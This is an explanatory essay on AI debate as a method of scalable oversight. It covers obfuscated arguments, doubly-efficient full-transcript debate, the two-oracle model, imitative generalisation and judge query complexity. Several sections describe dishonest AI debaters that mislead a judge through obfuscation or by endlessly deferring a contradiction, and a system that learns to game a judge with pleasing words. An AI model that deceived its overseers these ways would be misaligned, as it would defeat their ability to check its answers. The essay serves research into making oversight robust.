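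When neither debater can find a flaw in an argument, the judge still has to decide whether to accept it. In the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw, so a dishonest debater could win by obfuscating. If the judge instead rejected a long argument whenever the opponent insisted that it had a hidden flaw, a dishonest debater could defeat any long honest argument just by claiming that it had one. Calling such debates a draw doesn't solve the problem. Barnes told Filan that she was just as worried about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method whose debates always end in draws is useless.

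The two cases look alike only if the honest debater can't persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. If it could, the opponent's failure to find one would be good evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons the honest debater might fail to persuade the judge. The opponent may be unable to find flaws in an argument of that kind. The honest debater may not know whether the opponent could. Or it may know only from experience with many similar problems, and be unable to pass that experience on to the judge.

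### Can the honest debater expose the trick?

The factoring example is easier to answer than the physics trees. The honest debater can present a fairly short proof that the primality test works, and one reader asked why the judge couldn't simply check all of it. Barnes and Christiano say they don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. The opponent's failure to find an error would then count in favour of the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would count for little. The example shows that a flaw can be impossible to locate, but not that a judge would be fooled. Still, failure to find an error isn't always reassuring, since mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

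A judge might instead look for signs of obfuscation in the argument itself, but two possible signs also appear in honest arguments. The first is that the argument doesn't match the debater's actual reason for believing the conclusion. An honest expert may reach an answer through a shortcut or a trained instinct, then have to replace that reasoning with a long explanation that a lay judge can follow. The second is that the argument is long and fails if any one of many steps is wrong, which was also true of the honest physics trees.

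One reader suggested that the honest debater respond by starting a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step, but the honest debater probably can't always justify its suspicion. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messier than another without being able to say why. An obfuscated argument can work even if every expert finds it suspicious, as long as it looks normal to the judge and no expert can explain the suspicion in terms the judge can check.

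Barnes gave Filan an example in which one debater says that breaking problems down by energy has worked better than breaking them down by forces, and the other says the opposite. As with any rule of thumb learned from data, they could settle this only by reviewing the individual cases, which neither remembers. Barnes thought she might notice a suspicious approach in mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge in an unfamiliar field would always have this problem.

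The pipes debate suggests another reply. The honest side had its own short argument, that unequal jets would allow a perpetual motion machine, and a judge might have preferred it to the longer argument about pressure. Barnes and colleagues accept that this could have worked there. But the judge would have to compare the overall strength of two arguments, and they wanted debate to spare the judge that task because they expected it to become harder in fields the judge doesn't understand.

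These replies leave the honest debater relying on some further fact that the judge can check, such as that its proof is short, and the debater won't always have one. None of the replies proves, however, that obfuscated arguments will always go undetected.

### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if debaters could expose an error by following its branches at random. An argument can meet this condition by being small enough for a search to find even a single flaw, or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion stays true unless many steps are false.

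In a tree of 1,024 leaves where a single false leaf can make the conclusion false, a checker has to examine 1,014 leaves to have a 99% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the leaves were false, 44 random checks would give the same chance of finding a false one.

Debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in the complexity class MA, whose proofs are short enough for them to write down, rather than all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano admit that this limit may sound academic, but they believe it caused serious problems in the human debates. An expert can be right to be 90% confident in many answers even when nobody could write, in a reasonable time, an argument for them that a lay person could check step by step. The expert's reasoning is short because it relies on concepts that the expert trusts, partly from long experience.

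Debate could still help people check arguments too large for them to understand on their own, but those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation developers spend on training. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough. To supervise an AI system that makes such decisions, developers would need to find either a narrower class of arguments whose flaws debaters reliably find, or a reason to trust what the system has learned from data without having it argue for its conclusions.

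## Full-transcript debate and why the honest side can win it

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post on obfuscated arguments suggested addressing the problem by having both debaters write out their arguments in language the judge understands and read each other's before the debate. During the debate, they could quote short passages from the opponent's text. The honest debater would quote a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest one would have to answer with the sentences that support it.

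Barnes replied that this works, but only for questions whose arguments are short enough for the debaters to write down. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the method reaches MA rather than PSPACE. With written arguments, the debate takes about as long as the argument. Barnes still thought the suggestion was close to how people would run debate in practice.

Three years later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can win a debate of this kind with a realistic amount of computation. They called the approach doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, they contrast their result with the 2018 proof, where the honest debater might need to simulate exponentially many steps. In their proof, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even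 against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

### The protocol

The debaters argue about the result of a procedure, a list of instructions that they both know. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. Others need human judgement, which the theory treats as a black box. One debater, the author, claims that the procedure returns "yes", and the other, the reviewer, disputes this.

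1. The author writes the complete transcript, which gives the result of every step in order and ends with "yes".
2. The reviewer names one line that it says is wrong, along with the earlier lines that this step uses.
3. The judge reads only those lines and carries out the step. If the result matches the author's line, the author wins. If it doesn't, the reviewer wins.

The judge only has to decide whether the disputed line follows from the earlier lines, not whether those lines are true. Suppose line 40 gives a wrong total and line 41 correctly adds 3 to it. A reviewer that names line 41 loses, because the addition is right. To win, it has to name the line with the first error, which may be line 40 or an earlier one.

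### Why the honest debater wins in either role

If the right answer is "yes" and the author is honest, the author carries out the procedure once and writes down the result of each step. The judge repeats the step on whichever line the reviewer names and gets the same result. Even a reviewer with unlimited computing power can't find a wrong line, because the transcript doesn't contain one.

Now suppose the right answer is "no" and the author is dishonest. Its transcript must end with "yes" and the correct one ends with "no", so the two differ somewhere. The honest reviewer carries out the procedure itself, compares the transcripts, and names the first line that differs. Every earlier line is correct, so the step started from the right inputs and the author gave the wrong result. The judge repeats the step and sees the error. With unlimited computing power, the author could pick the most misleading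 false transcript, but it would still differ from the correct one at some line, and the reviewer would find that line in a single pass.

This makes precise the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list for their protocols. The honest debater needs about as much computation as solving the problem directly would take, and the dishonest debater loses no matter how much computation it has.

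Obfuscation fails in a full-transcript debate because the debater must write out its whole argument. In the recursive debate about the 617-digit number, the dishonest debater only had to name a few intervals in each round. Here it would have to write a line for each of more than 10^308 possible factors. With the tree of 1,024 uncertain statements, it would have to keep expanding the argument until each leaf was something a person could check, and the reviewer could then check them all.

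### A thousand complaints

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether more than half of 1,000 customer complaints describe a safety hazard. The procedure goes through the complaints in order, records whether a person would say each one describes a hazard, and keeps a running total. It answers "yes" if the final total is above 500. The transcript has 2,001 lines: 1,000 judgements, 1,000 running totals and the answer.

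If people would find a hazard in 480 of the complaints, the right answer is "no". A dishonest author has several ways to reach "yes", but each leaves a line that the reviewer can name:

| What the author falsifies | The reviewer names | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| 21 judgements, starting with complaint 212 | The judgement on complaint 212 | Reads complaint 212 |
| One running total, which rises by 22 instead of 1 | That total | Adds 1 to the previous total |
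| The answer, after a correct total of 480 | The answer | Compares 480 with 500 |

The judge reads at most one complaint instead of 1,000, and would still read at most one if there were a million. But the debaters would then have a thousand times as much to do, because they have to predict a person's judgement of every complaint, and the author has to write all the predictions down.

### The theorem

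Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their first theorem in terms of two properties of the procedure. T is the number of steps it takes, and S is the amount of memory it needs. For any question that such a procedure can settle, there is a debate that the honest side always wins, with these costs:

- Each honest debater runs for O(T log T) time.
- The judge runs for O(S log T) time.
- The judge consults human judgement O(1) times.

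The O means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) is a number that doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. Log T is the number of times you can halve T before reaching 1, which is 20 when T is about a million steps.

These figures are for a debate that uses binary search, in which the judge checks about log T states of size S and runs the last step. The debaters' work includes a factor of log T because recording a position in the computation takes about log T bits.

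A second theorem covers the complete transcript. The judge no longer has to read whole states, so S drops out, and what matters instead is l, the length of the question put to a person:

| | Search by halves | Complete transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes | About log T states | All T steps |
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Human judgements | O(1) | O(1) |

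The search by halves is a recursive debate, but obfuscation doesn't defeat it here because the honest debater can run the whole procedure. The honest side's advantage comes from being able to work through the entire argument, and writing the argument out ensures that the dishonest side hasn't used one too large for anyone to work through.

The term "doubly-efficient" comes from earlier work on proofs with a single prover, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies it to a method that removes the second debater.

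For training, the theorem means that whichever debater has the correct answer has a computationally feasible strategy that earns more reward than its opponent can. Rewarding wins should therefore favour honesty, although training isn't guaranteed to find that strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose running the debates after training, without any people. Users would trust the author's output unless the reviewer pointed out a flaw.

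### When the author also has to find the solution

In the complaints example, the manufacturer supplied the procedure. More often, people want an AI system to find a solution itself and explain why it is right. For this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues add an opening move in which the author writes a proposed solution and a justification, together called a witness. The rest of the debate is about whether the witness passes a check.

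Their example is whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The author has to propose a plan for answering this question, justify each part, and carry the plan out. The procedure under debate is to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and to execute the plan. Doing this in full would take very many human judgements, but the judge makes only those needed for the step the reviewer names.

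Adding a witness extends the method from questions with a known procedure to the versions of NP and MA that include human judgement. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a standard NP problem, deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. The AI system may have to search for a long time to find such a choice, but anyone can check it once it is written down.

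If the author's claim is false, no witness can pass the check, so any transcript the author writes contains a wrong line and the honest reviewer wins as before. If the claim is true, the honest author wins as long as it has a witness. The theorem doesn't count the time it takes to find one. An author with a true claim but no witness will lose, so a verdict against the author may only mean that it couldn't find a witness.

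### When people disagree about a step

Different people can give different answers to the same question, for instance whether a study has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to human judgements that are partly random, in which each question gets a "yes" with some probability. There is no longer a single correct transcript, so the debaters build one together, line by line:

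1. The author states the probability that the next line is "yes", given the lines so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the line becomes "yes".
3. The reviewer can stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people, and the author wins if the share who answer "yes" is close enough to the stated probability.
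4. If the reviewer never stops the debate, the last line decides it.

Suppose the author is reviewing studies on caffeine and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. The debaters' random numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, which add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records that the study is flawed, and the author leaves it out. If the reviewer thinks only 40% of people would find a flaw, it can stop the debate and have the judge ask people whether they find one.

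In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could choose an unusual result at every step. The joint coin toss solves this problem because its result is random if either debater's number is truly random, whatever the other debater does. Each debater gets its opponent's number from a separate copy of the opponent, so neither can adjust its own number in response.

Even so, the author could shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Over T steps, errors of around 1/T each can add up to a large change in the final answer. The theorem therefore covers only procedures that limit this effect, and it measures their sensitivity with a number K:

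change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any human answer

The same 1,000 complaints can give very different values of K, depending on the question:

| Question | Change in each human answer | Change in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a complaint picked at random describe a hazard? | 1 percentage point | At most 1 point |
| Do more than half describe a hazard, if people are evenly split on every complaint? | 1 point, from 50% to 51% | About 24 points, from 49% to 73% |
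| Is the number that describe a hazard odd, if every complaint is clear-cut? | 0.1 points, from certain to 99.9% certain | About 43 points |

K is therefore about 1 for the first question, at least 24 for the second and more than 400 for the third. The number of human judgements grows with K squared, so the theorem saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a transcript of 2,001 lines, that square root is about 45, so the theorem saves little work even on the second question. Li and colleagues defend a similar restriction in their own protocol. They say people should be very suspicious anyway of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements if a small change in any of them could overturn it.

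A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the 2023 proof, the judge would need about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, even when K is 1, because it has to detect errors of a fraction of a percentage point. A real debate might need far fewer, since proofs often use much larger constants than necessary. The researchers also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using different constants.

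The guarantee is also weaker than in the deterministic case. The author wins at least 60% of the time if it is honest and its claim is true, and at most 40% of the time if the claim is false and the reviewer is honest. If the judge took the majority verdict of 101 independent debates, it would side with the honest debater about 98% of the time, but this would take up to 101 times as much work.

### What the author has to be able to write

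All these results require the author to be able to write out its reasoning in a form that people could judge correct through careful and perhaps very long analysis. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "key requirement, and limitation". The debate saves people nearly all of that analysis, but it can't verify a conclusion that the analysis wouldn't have supported. This is why Li and colleagues say that doubly-efficient debate solves "a more limited class of problems" than the 2018 version.

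Some true answers have no such argument. In the discussion below his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski asks what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the answer is fish, no argument of any length could establish it from what we know today. An AI system might also find an answer in polynomial time by a method that has no human-judgeable transcript of polynomial length. Even a polynomial-length transcript may be far too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some other form of debate could cover such cases while giving the honest debater an efficient strategy.

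The debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities. In the complaints example, suppose 520 of the 1,000 complaints describe a hazard and an honest author predicts each judgement with 99.9% accuracy. The author has only about a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right. If it gets one wrong, the answer is still "yes", but the reviewer can point to that line and win. The deterministic protocol therefore penalises harmless mistakes as severely as lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether an approximately correct model of human judgement could be enough for the debaters, but don't have an answer.

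The theorem defines the correct answer as the one the procedure gives when people supply the judgements, so if people consistently mistake a certain electrical fault for a harmless one, the "honest" transcript will contain the same mistake. The version with random answers allows for disagreement between people, but not for errors that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such shared errors as a topic for future work, because debaters might learn to steer towards questions that people usually get wrong.

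*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) deals with human error more directly, in a setting where a person questions a single model and carries out the checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Someone has to supply upper limits on both rates for each use of the method.

### One objection or a long chain of them

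Demski reached a similar limit by considering fallible judges. The 2018 proof assumes a judge that makes no mistakes, while Demski assumes that a clever opening argument can fool the judge and that further turns are there to expose the trick. The judge still has to assess the opening argument on its merits, so the debate can settle only problems like those in NP.

For debate to reach PSPACE, the judge would have to accept a debater's claims about enormous computations unless the opponent disputed them. This in effect assumes that at least one debater is honest. Demski doesn't want judges to act as if this were true early in training, when it may often be false.

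Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that a single turn should be enough for NP if the judge can check a proposed solution and is allowed to answer "I don't know". Demski replied with the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find a short route through a list of cities. A judge can check a route by adding up the distances. But suppose the judge instead approves any route that the AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful". The system will then learn to use those words rather than find short routes, and the judge needs an opponent to point out the real distance. Shah accepted that one turn isn't enough with a judge like this.

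This defence works only if the judge understands the objection. Another commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* pointed out that a simple description of a flaw isn't enough, because the judge must also see that the argument has that flaw. The proof for full-transcript debate assumes that the judge will see this and check the disputed step correctly.

Another commenter asked about exponentially long explanations, which might take exponentially many debates to check if the judge can't trust undisputed claims. Demski answered that he claimed success only for problems like the travelling salesman problem, where the answer may be hard to find but its explanation is short.

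Demski also distinguished two standards of honesty. A statement meets the weaker standard if the opponent has no honest objection that would immediately change the judge's mind, and the stronger one if it would survive a chain of objections and replies. He expects the weaker standard to be easier to train, because a lie can lose on the next turn. Under the stronger standard, whether a lie loses depends on how well the debaters play all the later turns, and they may learn to keep postponing the contradiction. A recursive debate needs the stronger standard, whereas one objection is enough to decide a full-transcript debate.

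Demski gives an example of a debater that keeps postponing the contradiction. It claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 2 is one less than 2 + 3, which it says is 6. When the opponent challenges 2 + 3 = 6, the debater can defend it in the same way with larger numbers, and keep doing so until the debate runs out of time. It couldn't do this in a complete transcript, which has to end in steps that the judge can check.

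A commenter who had worked on the 2020 debate rules proposed something close to this format. Both debaters would commit to an argument tree, then each would point to the weakest node in a tree or to a branch that never reaches a checkable step. The commenter expected that debaters with limited computing power still couldn't support conclusions outside NP, because of obfuscated arguments.

Demski suggests going beyond NP by giving the judge more help. Developers would train the debaters with an unaided judge until they could trust the results on NP-like questions. They would then freeze those debaters and let the judge consult them during training of the next version. Each round would let the judge check larger steps, though Demski says the training procedure would need its own safety argument.

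## How long a complete argument becomes

In a full-transcript debate, the author has to write every line of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the author can do this when the argument has a manageable number of steps that humans can judge. An AI system may not reach its answers in steps like these. A model that has learned from millions of contracts might immediately identify an unenforceable clause, while an explanation that a lay person could check line by line might take hundreds of pages.

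In a recursive debate, the author would not have to write most of those pages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in a later paper that full-transcript debate gives up recursion entirely to avoid obfuscated arguments. The size of this drawback depends on how much longer the version of an argument that a human can judge is than the AI system's own version.

### One oracle for people and one for the AI system

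In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the theorem, members of the same team describe this difference in length by adding a second oracle to their model. The human oracle, H, gives the answer a person would give. The debater oracle, D, stands for the AI system's learned heuristics and gives their answer in a single step. Either oracle can also return "I don't know".

The researchers make two assumptions about how the oracles are related:

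- D has an answer to every question that H can answer, and may have answers to others. The AI system can predict what people would say, but it also knows things they don't.
- A procedure that consults only H can reproduce D's answer to any question z in O(c(|z|)) steps, where |z| is the length of the question.

The function c is the number of human-judgeable steps needed to translate one heuristic step. If the AI system decides in one step that a clause is unenforceable, and explaining this to a lay person takes 1,000 lines, then c is about 1,000 for that question. Without some limit on c, D could be so much more powerful than H that human judgement would be useless for checking it.

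### Explaining one verdict instead of a thousand

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and the author claims that all of them are enforceable. It reaches a verdict on each clause in one heuristic step, and each verdict takes 1,000 human-judgeable steps to explain. In a full-transcript debate, the author has to write 1,000,000 steps. The researchers describe a recursive debate with two levels that avoids most of this:

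1. The author writes its verdict on each of the 1,000 clauses.
2. The reviewer names one verdict that it says is wrong.
3. The author writes the 1,000-step explanation of that verdict alone.
4. The reviewer names one step of the explanation.
5. The judge checks that step, using at most one human judgement.

The author writes about 2,000 steps instead of 1,000,000. The reviewer also does less work, because it only compares 1,000 verdicts with its own and then checks one explanation.

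The honest side can win this debate if D has the right answer for every clause, because both debaters have the same heuristics. If the author gives a false verdict on clause 612, the reviewer's verdict will differ, so the reviewer knows to dispute that clause. The author's explanation of the verdict must then contain a wrong step, which the reviewer can find as in a full-transcript debate.

The same saving grows with every further level. The researchers imagine a series of debater oracles, each of which can answer harder questions than the one below it. A procedure of t steps that consults the lower oracle can reproduce any answer from the higher one, and the lowest level consults only people. With d levels, the complete argument has t^d steps, while the author in a recursive debate writes d × t. For t = 1,000:

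| Levels | Complete argument | Recursive debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 4,000 |

At 20 words a step, the complete argument with three levels would fill about 200,000 books of 100,000 words each, while the recursive version would fill a little over half of one book.

### When the heuristics have no answer

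These savings disappear if D returns "I don't know" for the individual clauses. Suppose both debaters know from a reliable source that exactly one of the 1,000 clauses is unenforceable, but neither can tell which. The author can still write "enforceable" next to every clause. The reviewer knows that one verdict is false, but its heuristics don't help it find which one.

To be sure of finding it, the reviewer might have to work through all 1,000 explanations, or 1,000,000 steps, which is as much work as the full-transcript debate required. If there are more levels and none of them has answers, the search likewise grows back to t^d steps.

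This is the obfuscated arguments problem in terms of the two oracles, and the factoring example shows that a dishonest debater can cause it with little effort. The researchers explored whether the reviewer could expose a bluff by asking test questions whose answers it secretly knows, but they found cases where this doesn't work.

Some gaps in a debater's knowledge do less harm. One reply to the post considers tasks such as finding the best product in a category. The debater that answers gives the best product it has found so far, and may know that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing power can then often win by finding it. Developers could run the debate twice, giving a different debater the extra computing power each time, and see whether the verdict changes. This is much less useful for factoring, where a debater that has done a large part of the search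 usually has no partial result to present.

### Polynomial can still mean impossible

Some of what an AI system computes might have no version that humans can judge. The researchers answer this objection with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's processing are both computations. If the thesis is true, people could therefore judge some version of the AI system's computation that is only polynomially longer than the original.

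The thesis is a conjecture, and quantum computers may be an exception to it. Even if it holds, the human-judgeable version may be far too long to write. An AI computation of n = 1,000 steps would become a million steps if the polynomial is n², a billion if it is n³, and 10^300 if it is n^100. The researchers use n^100 to show that a polynomial limit can be useless in practice. With that polynomial, even a two-step computation would expand into about 10^30 steps, and a machine that wrote a trillion steps a second would need about 40 billion years to write them.

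They also describe a case in which the version a human can judge is about as long as the model's entire training data, T, while the model's heuristics need only about T^(1/100) steps. That exponent is extreme, since it gives fewer than two steps for a training set of ten trillion words. But even with a much smaller gap, the complete argument would be too long to write. If the heuristics needed the square root of T, or about three million steps, the written argument would still need ten trillion to defend one answer.

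A computer could probably write down every multiplication in a neural network's calculation, and a person could in principle check them one at a time. This longer version of the argument would prove that the network's output is "unenforceable", but not that the clause is unenforceable, because the reason for trusting the network lies mostly in the examples it learned from. The two-oracle model leaves out this problem by assuming that D is right whenever it gives an answer.

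### Knowledge that comes from many examples

Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step or by learning patterns from data. Debate is designed for the first. They thought it plausible that a large share of what a model knows could be put in the form of step-by-step reasoning, even when the model itself had used a shortcut. The rest is harder to defend in a debate. For example, an expert may be right to be 90% confident in a judgement but unable to give a lay person a proof.

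In principle, a recursive debate could handle a rule of thumb by reviewing its record. In the procedure Barnes described to Filan, the honest debater says how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the opponent can dispute either figure. If they keep halving the disputed part, they get from a billion examples to one in 30 rounds, and the judge checks that example.

The honest debater would have to know the rule's exact record on every stretch of data that might come up, but training gives a model no reason to keep these results. Barnes called it completely unreasonable to expect debaters to play such a debate perfectly. In a full-transcript debate, the author would be no better off, because it would have to write out a billion results it no longer has.

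Either format can still use such a rule as a premise if the judge already trusts it. The judge might trust it because it has done well on a sample of cases with known answers, as people trust a weather forecaster without following the calculations. But then the debate checks only what follows from the rule, and the judge has to decide whether the new case is similar enough to the old ones for that record to apply.

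This leaves a gap in oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the goal of giving feedback as good as a person could give after understanding all of the AI system's reasons for an output and thinking about it for as long as they liked. Barnes and Christiano wanted a model that recommends a plan because of certain consequences to also tell people what those consequences are. But if the model expects a consequence only because the plan resembles thousands of earlier cases, it may have no argument for that expectation, and an opponent that sees a danger in the plan may be equally unable to prove it.

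The size of the gap is uncertain. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may lose track of their reasons because they have rarely needed to keep them. Debate rewards models for explaining themselves, so training might make their reasoning easier to explain. A reader of the two-oracle post raised another possibility, using the example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated texts. Such a model can't point to an example that proves a translation right, but a debater that lied about a translation might soon contradict itself. Neither Barnes nor the reader offered a test of these suggestions.

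### Writing down the knowledge instead of the argument

Barnes and Christiano hoped to reach this kind of knowledge with a different method, imitative generalisation. The AI system helps people find a description of what can be learned from the data, and people then use the description to answer new questions themselves, so the system doesn't have to justify each answer. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), Barnes explains a simplified version of Christiano's idea and calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The forum topic page *Scalable Oversight*, last edited in April 2026, still lists imitative generalisation beside debate.

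Barnes illustrates the method with photos of dogs. People want to label the breeds in a new set of photos but don't know the breeds. They have an older set with labels, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network trained on the old photos might learn to label any photo with a lot of white in its lower half as a husky. This rule and the description "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fit the old photos equally well, but the rule fails when a husky stands on grass. A person would find the description far more plausible before seeing any photos, and the method uses that judgement.

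Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling the photos. The aim is to find the z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions in advance. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following them would assign to label y for photo x, and the sum covers all the labelled photos. Suppose there are 100 photos of huskies and three candidate instructions:

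| A husky is a dog that | Plausibility in advance | Probability given to the right label, per photo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is fluffy and looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 90% | −15 |
| appears above a lot of white | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | −24 |
| has very short legs | 1 in 100 | 10% | −235 |

The photos rule out the short legs, and human plausibility rules out the white background. The procedure for a real task would be:

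1. People compare pairs of instructions, and pairs of labels given some instructions, and say which is more plausible. Models learn to predict these judgements.
2. A computer searches for the instructions with the highest score. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of them and the models train again.
3. People use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photos.
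4. Another model learns to imitate those labels and labels the rest.

The models only have to imitate people on the kinds of cases they trained on. A person makes the jump from snow to grass by reading the instructions and applying them to a new photo. If z could represent a full range of hypotheses with their probabilities, the result would be the same as if the person had learned from all the data by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities based on evidence. A person must also be able to predict the labels from the instructions, so an AI system couldn't score well with a pleasant-sounding explanation that left out what it relied on.

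The main attraction for debate is that people would summarise the data once, instead of going back to it whenever a debater relied on a rule of thumb. But instructions that contained everything a large model knows might still be far too long to read. Barnes suggests using debate, or a related method in which AI helpers answer subquestions, to find the parts that matter for a particular question. Debaters would then argue about what a long text contains, which suits debate better than arguing about a record that nobody kept. Whoever searches the text for the reader must still be trustworthy and have time to work through it.

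Finding good instructions may be just as hard. Neural networks usually learn through many tiny adjustments that each improve the score slightly, and nobody can adjust a sentence that way. Some knowledge may also be nearly impossible to put into words. Barnes gives the example of how proteins fold. Even for recognizing dogs, a few photos may teach a person more than a page of description.

A search for good descriptions can also go wrong by filling them with examples. In *WorldLLM* (2025), language models proposed written theories to help predict events in a text-based game. Some theories went beyond the data, as one would hope, by using general terms and even mentioning animals that weren't in the game. But most contained examples of events from the game, which made predictions much better in familiar situations and considerably worse in new ones. The experiment didn't test imitative generalisation,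 in which people would judge how plausible each theory is, but they might not find a list of true examples implausible.

As an alternative to a long text, Barnes lets z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that one unit responds to dogs' ears. The notes can treat some parts as black boxes. A blind person labeling photos from text alone would need instructions for processing every pixel, but they could work from features like floppy ears and fluffy coats if a network reliably detected them.

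But the notes could be false. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector", the network would do just as well on the old photos. Barnes hopes that people would notice a structure that makes no sense, such as a husky detector that responds to snow but not to ears, tail or coat. It is still unclear what notes would let a person use everything a network has learned, or judge whether it is plausible.

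## What each format asks of the judge

A complete argument can be too long for the debaters to write, but its length hardly affects how much the judge has to read. In theory, the judge reads very little in either format. But a human judge also has to understand the disputed step and judge it correctly, which takes more work than the theory accounts for.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a question correctly. The question is a yes-or-no function of n input bits, and the judge and both debaters know the function. The judge can read bits of the input and of what the debaters wrote, choosing each bit based on those already read. Deciding correctly means that the honest debater can force the right verdict on every input, whatever the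 opponent writes.

They work with circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates. An AND gate gives "true" if both its inputs are true, and an OR gate if at least one is. Suppose a grant programme accepts any applicant that is a charity or a school and that has either a budget under the limit or a sponsor who covers the excess. The circuit for this rule has four inputs and three gates. Its depth, the number of gates between an input and the result, is two.

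In the recursive version, the debaters move down the circuit one gate at a time. The debater who says the applicant is ineligible chooses at each AND gate, by pointing to a part it says is false. The other chooses at each OR gate, by pointing to a part it says is true. Here the first debater points to the budget condition, and the second answers that a sponsor covers the excess. The judge reads these two choices and looks up whether there is a sponsor, for a total of three bits. In general, the judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth.

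In the full-transcript version, one debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and the two inputs. Numbering the gates takes log(size) bits, where size is the number of gates and the log is base 2, so the judge reads at most log(size) + 3 bits, which is five bits for the grant programme.

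### A million gates

A balanced circuit with 1,048,576 (2^20) inputs has 1,048,575 gates in 20 levels. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Walk down the circuit | Write out every gate |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters write | 20 bits | About 1,050,000 bits |
| Judge reads | 21 bits | 23 bits |
| Gates an honest debater evaluates, if it has no shortcut | About a million | About a million |

The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every input, the judge has to read at least log n bits, which is 20 here. With only 19, each determining where to look next, there are at most 524,287 places the judge could ever look, so about half the inputs could never affect the verdict. Even a judge that can toss coins and may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log n − 3 bits, or 17.

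As in any recursive debate, the walk reduces how much the debaters write but not necessarily how much they compute, since they still have to know which branch is false. The saving matters when every gate stands for a claim in English, because at 20 words a claim, the full transcript would run to about 21 million words. It hardly matters for a circuit, since a computer can write a million bits in an instant.

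When an argument is long and thin, writing it out in full can even reduce how much the judge reads. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge might read 1,001 bits to follow the walk through the circuit in a recursive debate, but only 23 bits to check one gate in a full transcript.

### Twenty bits for a very hard question

The main theorem covers far harder questions than these. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE, except that the judge can also use a table of polynomial size that depends only on the length of the input.

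The proof that so few bits are enough starts from the 2018 theorem, in which the judge reads the whole debate and runs a polynomial-time check on it. The proof adds a final stage where one debater writes out that check gate by gate and the other names a gate. This stage applies the full-transcript method to the judge's check.

The converse holds because such a judge, if it reads a × log n bits, has fewer than n^a places it could look across all possible answers. The debaters can skip rounds the judge would never look at, so the debate needs only polynomially many rounds. The table lists where the judge looks next after each answer.

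For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries. The exact number depends on the size of the judge's original check. A check with n gates gives a bound of 23 bits and one with n³ gates gives 63, which is still very little to read. Proving that a question needs many more bits would also be hard. A proof that some problem in NP needs log n + 6 bits would show that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best such result they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

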